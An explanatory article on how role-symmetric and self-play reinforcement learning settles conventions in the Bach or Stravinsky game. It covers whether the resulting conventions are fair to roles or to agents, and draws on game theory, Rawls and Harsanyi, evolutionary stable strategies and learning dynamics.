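# Role-symmetric training and the fairness of the conventions that reinforcement learning agents learn

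## What is role-symmetric training, and when is a convention fair?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to increase the total reward over time. When several agents act together and each agent's reward depends on what the others do, researchers call the interaction a game. Every game has roles, which are positions with their own actions, information and payoffs (the rewards an agent receives in that role). Examples of roles are white and black in chess, the buyer and seller of a used car, and the player who proposes a split of some money and the player who accepts or refuses it.

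A common way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies better than those of human experts. A recent example is Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. It learned from 163 million games against itself and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

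In self-play, the same network often plays both sides. A shared policy is one set of parameters that plays every role. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation game, with a prompt stating which player the model is. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, did the same with whole conversations. A single model speaks for all the participants, and each participant receives its own score at the end. For instance, the model might speak for both the buyer and the seller of a vehicle, who have opposed price limits. Developers can also draw the opponents from a population of different policies, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats as a generalisation of self-play.

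All of these can be forms of role-symmetric training, in which the same agent or policy gets experience of every role under the same learning rule. In any game with more than one stable way of being played, we need to check whether such an agent treats every role alike, rather than infer it from the agent having no side of its own to favour.

### One game, two conventions

The simplest game in which the inference can fail is Bach or Stravinsky (older texts call it Battle of the Sexes). Two players each choose a concert without knowing the other's choice. Both want to end up at the same concert, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

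| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both players choose Bach. Player 2 would prefer that both choose Stravinsky, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Player 1 has no reason to switch either. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has two obvious equilibria, one where both players choose Bach and one where both choose Stravinsky.

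The game has a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise independently. If player 2 picks Bach with probability 2/5, player 1 earns the same from choosing Bach (3 × 2/5 = 6/5) as from choosing Stravinsky (2 × 3/5 = 6/5). The same holds for player 2 when player 1 picks Bach with probability 3/5. This equilibrium treats the players equally, but they go to different concerts 52 percent of the time and earn an average of only 1.2 each, less than the 2 a player gets when both attend the concert that player likes less.

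The players do much better if they use a coin toss that both can see. If they go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always meet, and each gets an average of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because a common signal links the players' choices.

The usual view is that players settle on one of these by following a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave what is still the usual account of conventions in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought*, a paper from August 2026, calls it arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions. Everyone in a population conforms to some regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms. Some other regularity would have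 worked on the same terms, and all of this is common knowledge. Driving on the right is the standard example.

Lewis also required that everyone have approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Bach or Stravinsky fits this condition poorly, since the players rank the two concerts in opposite orders. Researchers in multi-agent learning use the word "convention" more loosely. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. This sense is useful for trained agents, whose "expectations" amount to policies that training has fitted to one another. In one of the paper's experiments, ten agents had to reach their goals through simulated traffic. Separate training runs ended in two incompatible conventions, driving on the left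 and driving on the right. Agents scored well with their training partners and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

Nobody in that experiment was worse off for driving on the left. In Bach or Stravinsky somebody is always worse off, which makes it what Stastny and colleagues call a bargaining problem: a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. (In two-player zero-sum games such as Go the issue does not arise, because every equilibrium gives a role the same payoff.)

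Bach or Stravinsky favours neither player. If we swap the two players, the payoffs at Bach become 2 and 3, but exchanging the names of the concerts then restores the original table. A game that passes this check is symmetric. Tic-tac-toe fails it because its rules give the first player an advantage. So if player 1 does better than player 2 among agents trained on Bach or Stravinsky, the gap must come from the convention they learned rather than the rules.

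A convention is impartial if it stays the same under such a swap. The swap turns both-at-Bach into both-at-Stravinsky and vice versa, so neither is impartial, but it leaves the coin toss unchanged. Stastny and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game every impartial welfare function (a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the players' payoffs) selects the fair coin toss, provided the agents can use one.

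### Fair to the roles or fair to the agents

Suppose training has settled on Bach. An agent that plays each role in half of its games earns 3 per game in one role and 2 in the other, an average of 2.5. Every agent that rotates this way earns the same average, so the convention is fair between agents.

Suppose a marketplace uses the trained model to bargain for both sides, always with the seller as player 1 and the buyer as player 2. Over a thousand games, the sellers collect 3,000 and the buyers 2,000. Someone who only buys does not benefit from the same model doing well for sellers.

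Work on multi-agent learning tends to measure fairness across agents. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes fairness in terms of how returns are distributed among agents, and *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a fairness measure as a function of the agents' expected returns. Rotating roles can remedy unfairness measured this way. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that players in a symmetric game can use the joint policy with the highest total payoff and swap places at the start of every episode, which also maximises the lowest payoff that any of them receives. This works only for those who actually swap places. When the roles belong to different people, the rotation happens only in training, and the buyer does not benefit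 from it.

Averaging over the roles can also hide the gap from the people who run the training. A shared policy that plays both roles averages 2.5 per role under the Bach convention, the Stravinsky convention and the coin toss, so a single learning curve looks the same in all three cases. Only a separate score for each role shows the difference. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game, but they use it to stabilize learning, subtracting it from the rewards so that a role's built-in advantage is not mistaken for good play. Jiang and colleagues test their model in an arena where it talks with the base model it started from, which compares the two models regardless of the role each plays.

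### Fair before training or after it

Chance also complicates the question of whether a convention is fair. Suppose a training procedure ends at Bach in half of its runs and at Stravinsky in the other half. Each role's expected payoff is 2.5 before training starts, but once a run is over, one role gets 3 and the other gets 2 in every game the resulting model plays.

Economists who study fair division call the two standards ex-ante and ex-post fairness. Ex-ante fairness concerns expected utilities, while ex-post fairness, according to *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), has to hold in every realisation. The order of averaging changes the result here. The lower of the two roles' expected payoffs is 2.5, while the payoff of whichever role did worse in each run, averaged over runs, is 2.

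Equal expected treatment is not enough to guarantee a fair outcome, as two cases from *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) show. In the first, two people with equal claims want a single indivisible item. One of them must go without, and a lottery is the fair way to decide who. In the second, there are two equally valuable items, and the winner of the lottery takes both. Each person still has an even chance beforehand, but the result is unfair because each could have had one item.

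Bach or Stravinsky can resemble either case, depending on what the agents can do when they play. If they can see the same coin flip, or meet often enough to take turns, each role could average 2.5, so a model that always goes to Bach favors one role, much like giving both items to one side. If they meet once and share no signal, the only equal equilibrium pays each role 1.2, and a lottery between the two concerts is much better for both.

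In a sense, the training run is itself a lottery that picks the convention. A program's random choices follow from a starting number, the seed, and copies of one trained model share the outcome just as two players share the sight of a coin toss. But the training lottery is drawn only once. If the players toss a coin in each game, the results even out over a thousand games, whereas the seed's result applies to all thousand. The developer can also rerun the training. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one whose convention suits its best customers has chosen that convention, even though each run was random.

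### A test with 100 seeds

Role-symmetric training could be impartial, arbitrary or biased. If it is impartial, every run produces a convention that treats the roles equally. If it is arbitrary, each run produces a convention that favours one role, and chance determines which. If it is biased, the conventions favour one role more often than the other because of how agents learn to play it.

A single training run cannot show whether training is biased. Training that picks a convention arbitrarily would produce a model that always goes to Bach in half of all runs, and biased training might produce one in most runs. To distinguish the two, the experimenter repeats the training with 100 different seeds and changes nothing else. The experimenter then freezes each finished policy, has it play both roles against itself for many games, and records the average payoff of each role. The figures below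 are calculated examples of what to look for, not experimental results.

| Training is | Runs ending at (3, 2) | Runs ending at (2, 3) | Runs ending at (2.5, 2.5) | Average over runs, player 1 and player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Arbitrary | about 50 | about 50 | 0 | about 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Biased (example) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 2.8 and 2.2 |

Averages over seeds are a poor summary because, as the last column shows, they are the same for impartial and arbitrary training. Yet arbitrary training always puts one side at a disadvantage, and impartial training never does. The experimenter therefore has to look at each run individually.

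Chance has to be accounted for when distinguishing arbitrary training from biased training. If each run is a fair toss between the two concerts, the number of runs that end at Bach has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Counts between 40 and 60 are therefore unremarkable, while a count of 80 is six standard deviations from the middle and would almost never happen by chance. A mild bias is harder to detect. If the true rate is 55 percent, 100 runs will usually give a count that a fair toss could easily have given, and even with 400 runs the bias would go undetected about half the time. Ten runs are nearly useless, because a fair toss splits them 8 to 2 or more unevenly about one time in nine.

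Ten runs can be enough when they all end the same way. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) reports a small experiment on Bach or Stravinsky with the same payoffs of 3 and 2. Both players' objectives included a penalty for any difference between long-run attendance at Bach and at Stravinsky. In ten trials from random starting points, the players always reached the same approximate equilibrium, in which each votes for its own favourite 60 percent of the time. This outcome is impartial, but it is the separate randomising described earlier, which earns each player 1.2 in concert payoffs. Two simulated learners of the same type did even worse in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026). Each held out for its own favourite in the one-off game, so both earned nothing, and that result was also equal. A proper version of the test would need a column for such runs and would have to give the size of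 the payoffs as much weight as the gap between them.

"Arbitrary" means something stronger in this test than in Lewis's account. Lewis required only that some other convention could have served, which is still true when a procedure reaches Bach in 80 of 100 runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor has proposed that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely an outcome was to emerge. On that view, a convention that emerges in 80 of 100 runs is less arbitrary than one that emerges in 50, and counting how many seeds reach each convention gives a rough measure of the difference.

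The count alone does not identify the cause of an 80 to 20 split. The payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky cannot explain it, because they are symmetric between the roles, so something in the training must differ. It may be the order of the updates, a starting policy that favours one concert, or the amount of practice a role needs before its actions earn reward. To test the last possibility, an experimenter could make one role harder to learn without changing the payoffs, then train agents on another 100 seeds to see whether the split changes.

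## Does one policy for every role have to treat the roles equally?

A single policy for every role can still treat the roles unequally, and in Bach or Stravinsky the usual way of training one leads away from equal treatment. What a shared policy can learn depends on two choices developers make before training. The first is whether the policy's input identifies the role it is playing (a visible role) or not (a hidden role). The second is whose reward drives the updates. Own-reward training changes each role's behaviour to raise that role's own payoff, even when a single network controls both roles. Shared-reward training changes all behaviour to raise the sum of the payoffs.

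### When the policy can see its role

A shared policy that receives its role as an input can follow a different rule in each role. In Bach or Stravinsky, it chooses Bach with probability p as player 1 and probability q as player 2. Training can change p and q separately, so the policy can learn the Bach convention (p = q = 1), just as two unrelated agents could. The symmetry of the game does not prevent this. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a symmetry of the game, which concerns how every possible policy scores, from a symmetry of the one policy that training selects, which may lack the game's symmetry.

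Agents can usually tell which role they have. Liu and colleagues told each language model in its prompt which player it was, and even without a label, a buyer's price limit or a proposer's list of moves reveals the role. When agents would otherwise be indistinguishable, developers often add a label, which *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) describes as common practice. Each agent's observation includes a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position that matches the agent's number, so agents that share a policy can specialise. This helps when a team has different jobs to divide up, but in a bargaining problem the same label lets the policy learn that player 2 gives way.

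Own-reward training tends to produce lopsided conventions of this kind. Player 1's expected payoff is 3pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), which changes at the rate 5q − 2 as p increases, so player 1 moves towards Bach whenever q is above 2/5. Player 2's payoff changes at the rate 5p − 3 as q increases, so player 2 moves towards Bach whenever p is above 3/5. Both rates are zero at p = 3/5 and q = 2/5, the equilibrium in which the players randomise independently and earn 1.2 each. But the balance there is precarious. If q drifts up to 0.45, player 1 gains by choosing Bach more often, p rises above 3/5, and player 2 then gains from Bach as well, until both always choose it. If q drifts down to 0.35 instead, the players end up at Stravinsky. (Which way a run drifts depends on the details of learning.)

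Shared-reward training removes the conflict between the roles, but a developer who adopts it for the sake of fairness has no guarantee of an even split. The payoffs add up to 5 when the players meet and to 0 when they miss each other, so the expected total is 5[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. The Bach convention, the Stravinsky convention and a fair coin toss between them all score 5, so the score does not depend on how the players divide the 5.

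### Choosing without knowing your role

In a debate about justice, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is a choice someone makes without knowing whose place they will take. In his *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the chooser assumes a probability of 1/n of taking the place of each of a society's n members and picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which is always the one with the highest average utility. Shared-reward training puts a policy in much the same position with n = 2, because the policy plays each role in half of its games and the updates raise its average payoff. Harsanyi's chooser would also be indifferent between the Bach convention and the coin toss, because both have an expected payoff of 2.5.

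The philosopher John Rawls also asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. Rawls's chooser picks the arrangement whose worst place is best, a rule called maximin, and does not assign chances to the places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and lacks only the knowledge of which person they are, whereas Rawls's parties know no particular facts about themselves or their society. Rawls meant his method for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a concert game is only an analogy. In that game, Rawls's chooser picks the coin toss, because the worse-off role averages 2.5 under it and 2 under the Bach convention.

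Harsanyi thought maximin irrational. He argued that a New Yorker who followed it in daily life, if offered a poor job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, would have to take the poor one because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls, by Harsanyi's account, objected to probabilities that rest on no empirical evidence. This objection is weak against role-symmetric training, because the program really does put the policy in each role half the time. It is stronger once people use the trained model, because the buyer in the marketplace never had a chance of being the seller. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory, and that Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Shared-reward training is impersonal in the same way, since it adds up payoffs without regard to which role receives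 them.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, apply Rawls's phrase to AI systems. If every agent runs the same learned parameters and is equally likely to start in any position, the game of choosing those parameters beforehand is symmetric, even when the positions differ. The choice favours no agent because all of them follow the same plan. "Choose Bach as player 1 and Bach as player 2" is such a plan. It treats the agents symmetrically but gives one role a payoff of 3 and the other 2.

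### When the policy cannot see its role

Hiding the role requires deleting the player's number and giving the options relative names, such as "my favourite" and "the other player's favourite". If the options are still called Bach and Stravinsky, a policy that isn't given its role can still learn to choose Bach, and the payoffs are 3 and 2 again. Programs for chess and Go use a similar relative description when they turn the board to face the player about to move, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*.

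The policy is now a single number, x, the probability of insisting on one's own favourite. The players meet if player 1 insists and player 2 gives way, which happens with probability x(1 − x) and pays them 3 and 2. They also meet if player 2 insists and player 1 gives way, which is equally likely and pays them 2 and 3. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

3x(1 − x) + 2x(1 − x) = 5x(1 − x).

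The roles earn the same whatever x is, and training affects only how much they earn. Shared-reward training maximises 5x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2, where each player gets 1.25. Own-reward training earns slightly less because each role's update treats the other player's behaviour as fixed, although both players run on the same parameters. Against a partner who insists with probability x, insisting earns 3(1 − x) and giving way earns 2x. Insisting earns more until x reaches 3/5, the equilibrium that was unstable when roles were visible. Each player then gets 5 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 1.2.

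A deterministic policy would do worse. The players would never meet, because both would insist if x is 1 and both would give way if x is 0. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that any shared deterministic policy produces identical outputs for all agents with the same observations. It cites a 1980 proof by Angluin that deterministic rules cannot break the symmetry in a network of anonymous machines. Letting one agent move first doesn't help either, because agreeing on who goes first is the same problem.

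This difficulty also applies to a public coin. If two hidden-role players see only "heads", they have the same information as before and respond in the same way. The toss has to identify a concert. One player then learns that it is their own favourite and the other that it is their partner's, so both can follow the single rule "go to the chosen concert". Each player's expected payoff is 2.5.

The table gives the stable results of each kind of training, as average payoffs to player 1 and player 2.

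| | No coin | A coin that names a concert |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible roles, own-reward** | 3 and 2, or 2 and 3 | the same, or 2.5 each |
| **Visible roles, shared-reward** | 3 and 2, or 2 and 3 | the same, or 2.5 each |
| **Hidden roles, own-reward** | 1.2 each | 2.5 each |
| **Hidden roles, shared-reward** | 1.25 each | 2.5 each |

With a coin, then, hiding the roles makes the players equal without lowering their average payoff. Without one, equality lowers the average from 2.5 to 1.25, and it is hard to find anyone who should want it. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the Bach convention because its average is higher. Rawls's chooser also prefers it, because player 2 gets 2 under the Bach convention and only 1.25 under equality, and Rawls accepted inequalities that benefit the least advantaged. If the players play the game only once and without a signal, a developer who hides the roles to protect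 player 2 makes player 2 worse off.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents also failed to coordinate when their roles were hidden. Removing their identifying labels made their policies fully symmetric, and the variance of their learning errors kept fluctuating instead of settling.

### An equal equilibrium always exists

The equilibrium at x = 3/5 is an example of a general result. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries, which in Bach or Stravinsky means an impartial one. Roughly, his proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn more. If the original policies treat interchangeable players alike, the adjusted policies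 do too. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one such set of policies unchanged, and if no player can gain by shifting, that set is an equilibrium.

A symmetric game therefore always has an equilibrium that treats the roles equally, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this equilibrium yields high rewards or that a learning process will find it. Tewolde and colleagues proved that, for games in general, finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same class of worst-case difficulty as finding any equilibrium at all.

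In team games, where all players receive the same payoff, requiring an equilibrium to respect the symmetries makes it harder to find. Finding some equilibrium is easy, because the highest entry in the payoff table is one. Finding one that respects the symmetries is CLS-complete, which means it is as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves in general, so gradient descent is about the best method available short of a breakthrough in complexity theory. Finding such an equilibrium is easy in two-player zero-sum games and in games with so many symmetries that only a few distinct kinds of action remain.

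Tewolde and colleagues also warn against respecting symmetries without looking at the game first. In their example, two players each pick a colour and score only if they match. Each gets 12 points for matching on yellow, blue or green, and 10 for matching on red. Nothing distinguishes the three 12-point colours, so symmetric players who aim for one of them must choose at random. They match a third of the time and average 4 points each. They do better by both choosing red, which gives them 10 each. Without red, symmetric players can average at most 4 in a single round.

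Ignoring the symmetry between roles is also risky, because a lopsided convention beats the symmetric equilibrium only when both players follow the same one. In the game of chicken, each player prefers that the other give way, and both do very badly if neither does. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player loses 0.1 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. If each instead follows the lopsided equilibrium in which the other gives way, both lose 10. Self-play leads agents in the same training run to follow the same convention, but it doesn't do this for agents from different runs.

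### Why a shared reward does not hold the equal outcome in place

Suppose a developer trains with hidden roles and a shared reward, reaches x = 1/2, and then reveals the roles and continues training. Emmons and colleagues proved two results about what can happen next. Both are about team games, and Bach or Stravinsky becomes a team game when each player's reward is the sum of the payoffs.

If no small change that all the interchangeable players make together would raise the team's payoff, then no player can raise it alone by any change, small or large. If one player could raise it by switching to some action, every player could instead shift a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one player's behaviour changes would be proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change would be proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The team would therefore gain on average,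 which contradicts the assumption that no small common change helps.

At x = 1/2 the players meet half the time, and they still meet half the time if player 1 switches to always choosing Bach. Retraining one role by itself achieves nothing. (This is an equilibrium only for players who care about the total. A player who cares about its own payoff would insist more often, up to x = 3/5.)

Retraining both roles together, however, can raise the total payoff. If both players choose Bach with probability 0.6, they meet with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the total rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Further steps in the same direction raise it to 5, when both always choose Bach. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside a class of degenerate games in which randomising makes no difference to the payoff, a symmetric optimum is stable under small joint changes that treat the players differently if and only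 if it involves no randomising. The choice of red in the colour game is therefore stable, but the even split between the two concerts is not.

To see how common the unstable cases are, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each game 20 times for its best symmetric solution. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best solution they found involved randomising, and was therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on game size. The best solution never involved randomising in games where matching actions always pay best. Games in which teams have to divide up different tasks, or players have to settle who gives way, are unlikely to reward matching in this way.

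### Owners and intruders

Own-reward training has a parallel in biology, in the study of which behaviours natural selection can sustain. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) consider two animals that contest a resource worth V. Each can escalate and risk an injury that lowers its fitness by D, or it can display and retreat if the other escalates. Maynard Smith and Parker look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare mutants cannot displace once everyone follows it. This requires that a mutant either does worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself, or does equally well against it but does worse against other mutants than the common strategy does.

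When D is greater than V and nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D. With V = 2 and D = 4, each animal escalates half the time and gains 0.5 per contest on average. Now suppose one animal owns a territory and the other is an intruder, both know it, and ownership affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of winning a fight. A strategy then has to specify behaviour in both roles. The mixture is no longer stable, and two conventions replace it: escalate as owner and retreat as intruder, or the reverse. Under either convention, the animals never fight, and an animal that is the owner in half of its contests gains V/2 = 1 per contest on average.

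Selten (1988) proved this in general in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980. If two opponents always have different roles and each animal knows its own, an evolutionarily stable strategy cannot randomise in any role. This holds even if the animals are not fully informed about the opponent's role.

Bach or Stravinsky shows why. With hidden roles, take a population that insists with probability 3/5 and a mutant that insists with some other probability y. The two strategies do equally well against the population. Against mutants, the population's strategy earns 5(3/5 − y)² more than the mutant's, which is always positive. For example, if mutants insist more often than the population does, two mutants who meet fail to coordinate more often, which lowers their payoff.

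With visible roles, a mutant can change its behaviour as player 1 without changing its behaviour as player 2. When two such mutants meet, only one of them is player 1, so the new behaviour never meets itself and its advantage doesn't shrink as it spreads. The same is true of the rates of change under own-reward training. With hidden roles, the gain from insisting is 3 − 5x, which shrinks as x grows, whereas with visible roles, player 1's gain from Bach is 5q − 2, which does not depend on p.

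Selten's condition that opponents have different roles matters because mixed strategies can be stable again when opponents may share a role. Kôno (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games*, notes that an owner never meets another owner, but a large animal may meet another large one. In Kôno's version of the contest, if injuries are equally harmful in both roles, mixing in both roles is stable only when animals meet opponents of their own role more often than they would by chance. Bach or Stravinsky and the marketplace both satisfy Selten's condition in full, because player 1 always meets player 2 and sellers bargain only with buyers.

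The animals in Selten's model use their roles to coordinate, as they might use a coin toss. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that when the roles do not affect the payoffs, the stable strategies produce exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game. Such a convention is fair to an animal that is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder, because the animal gets the outcome of each role in turn, but a person who only ever buys always gets the buyer's outcome.

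Either convention can be stable in the model, although Parker and Rubenstein add in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that the fights it prevents must be damaging enough. In nature, the first arrival keeps a territory in many species, while the reverse convention is almost nonexistent, according to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*. The symmetric model cannot explain this, so theorists have had to add some difference between owners and intruders, such as how much each values the territory.

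## If the roles are interchangeable, what decides which one does better?

Own-reward training with visible roles drives the players of Bach or Stravinsky away from the equal outcome and towards one of the two concerts. The game itself favours neither concert, so the choice has to come from where a run starts and from the accidents of learning. Two equations describe the path a run takes, with p and q again the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose Bach:

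p′ = p(1 − p)(5q − 2)

q′ = q(1 − q)(5p − 3)

The prime marks a rate of change during training. The last factor in each line is what the player gains by choosing Bach instead of Stravinsky. The factors before it slow the change once a player has nearly settled on one concert, because the player then rarely tries the other.

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives equations of this form from Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. These equations have an extra term for exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries the action with the lower estimate. Without that term, they are the replicator equations that biologists use to model evolving populations.

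### A saddle between two concerts

Both rates are zero at the equal outcome, p = 3/5 and q = 2/5. To see what happens close by, write p = 3/5 + a and q = 2/5 + b, with a and b small. Both p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are then about 6/25, so a′ ≈ 1.2b and b′ ≈ 1.2a. Adding and subtracting these gives

(a + b)′ ≈ 1.2(a + b) and (a − b)′ ≈ −1.2(a − b).

The difference between a and b shrinks towards zero while their sum grows exponentially. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because a ball on a saddle rolls back to the middle if pushed towards the front or rear but falls off if pushed to the side.

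The sum a + b equals p + q − 1, so a run near the saddle leaves in one direction if p + q is above 1 and in the other if it is below. The same rule holds far from the saddle. If q = 1 − p, the equations give p′ = p(1 − p)(3 − 5p) and q′ = −p′, so a run that starts on the line p + q = 1 stays on it and moves to the equal outcome. No other run can cross the line. Suppose a run starts at p = 0.3 and q = 0.8. Player 2 usually goes to Bach and player 1 to Stravinsky, so each has a reason to move towards the other's concert, and p rises while q falls. Since p + q stays above 1, p reaches 3/5 while q is still above 2/5. From there both players do better by choosing Bach more often, and both probabilities rise to 1. Runs that start below the line end at Stravinsky in the same way.

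An agent that begins by choosing at random has p = q = 1/2, which is on the line. Under the equations, two such agents reach the equal outcome and stay there, earning 1.2 each. But real agents learn from a limited number of games, and early luck will push them off the line. If a training run near the saddle has p + q too high by 0.001, the excess grows to 0.4 in about five units of training time. Making the initial excess a thousand times smaller delays this by about six units, but the run still ends at Bach.

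Swapping the players and the concerts' names turns a start at (p, q) into one at (1 − q, 1 − p), its mirror image across the line. So if a training procedure is as likely to produce any start as its mirror image, and treats both roles alike afterwards, half its runs will end at each concert, which is the arbitrary result in the test with 100 seeds.

A shared policy can easily miss that condition. Before it has learned to use its role label, it has p = q, so a slight lean towards Bach, say 0.52 in both roles, puts the run on the Bach side. If the lean comes from randomly chosen starting parameters, it will vary with the seed. But if every run begins from the same pretrained language model, and that model happens to prefer the word "Bach", all 100 runs could end at Bach. (Unequal learning speeds also move the line.)

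The saddle is one case of a general theorem. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) explains that, under the replicator equations, a state is stable and attracts nearby runs if and only if it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing its policy alone. The two concert outcomes are strict equilibria, but the equal outcome is not, because each player there earns the same from either choice. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved a matching result for a broad family of learning algorithms, including the case where each player sees only its own noisy payoffs.

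Heavy exploration can hold the players at an equal outcome. Kianercy and Galstyan set the amount of exploration with a number called the temperature. At a low temperature, an agent nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated payoff, and at a high one it chooses almost at random. They found that above a critical temperature there is only one resting point, and every run goes there. For the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky, their formulas give a critical temperature of about 1.24. At that temperature, player 1 chooses Bach about 55 percent of the time and player 2 about 45 percent. Each earns roughly 1.24, so they are equal mainly because neither has learned much. If a developer then lowers the temperature, as is common late in training, the equal point becomes unstable again and the players drift to one of the concerts.

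### Who steps aside

Something similar happens with neural networks in a game that takes many moves. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents on a 64-by-64 grid. Each started at one edge and earned a reward for reaching the opposite edge. Colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side brought a large penalty, and every frame spent on the way brought a small one. In one version the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at a right angle. The starting positions were symmetric in both.

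Reddi and Vinnicombe found that one agent learned to go straight to its goal, while the other stepped out of the way when they faced each other and waited when their paths crossed. Neither agent could do better by changing its behaviour alone, since if both went straight, they would crash. The researchers had expected the agents to share the work of avoiding each other, but that would not have lasted, because if one agent always makes room, the other saves time by going straight.

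The agent that reached its goal first during training became the one that went straight. It then refined its route, and the other agent had to learn to move around it. Reddi and Vinnicombe say chance decided which agent got there first, which is plausible, but they don't report how many runs they did or how often each agent won. Their study is good evidence that identical learners can adopt unequal roles, but only weak evidence that each is equally likely to get the better one.

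### A difference of less than one percent

Hiding the roles works only if mirrored positions give both players identical observations. In software, the observations may not match exactly, and even a small difference could lead the two players to behave differently.

In *ToriLLE*, Kanervisto and Hautamäki (2019) trained agents to play Toribash, a fighting game in which two players set the joint states of their humanoid figures each turn. Their program centred and rotated the observations so that both players should see the same thing from their own side. They trained the agents in three runs, mostly against copies of themselves, then had 46 saved versions fight one another 100 times per pairing in each player order. Player 1 often dominated, even when the same agent controlled both fighters.

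At the start of these fights, the two players received the same observations and took the same actions. A turn later, some of Player 2's observations differed from Player 1's by less than 1 percent, which was enough to make Player 2 act differently. Kanervisto and Hautamäki traced the difference to rounding errors in the rotation and possibly to imprecision in the game's simulation. Player 1 repeatedly gained the advantage, tearing off Player 2's arm and throwing it to the ground, which counts as a win. Training then reinforced a strategy that worked only against an opponent making those particular moves.

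The learning agent always played as Player 1, so this was not role-symmetric training. Practice as Player 2 might have taught it to handle the slightly different numbers, and Kanervisto and Hautamäki recommend training in both roles for this reason. Still, their result suggests that attempts to hide the roles can fail, because a rounding error on only one side can work as a role label. Unlike an accident of sampling, the error may also be the same in every run, and could then favour the same role across all 100 seeds.

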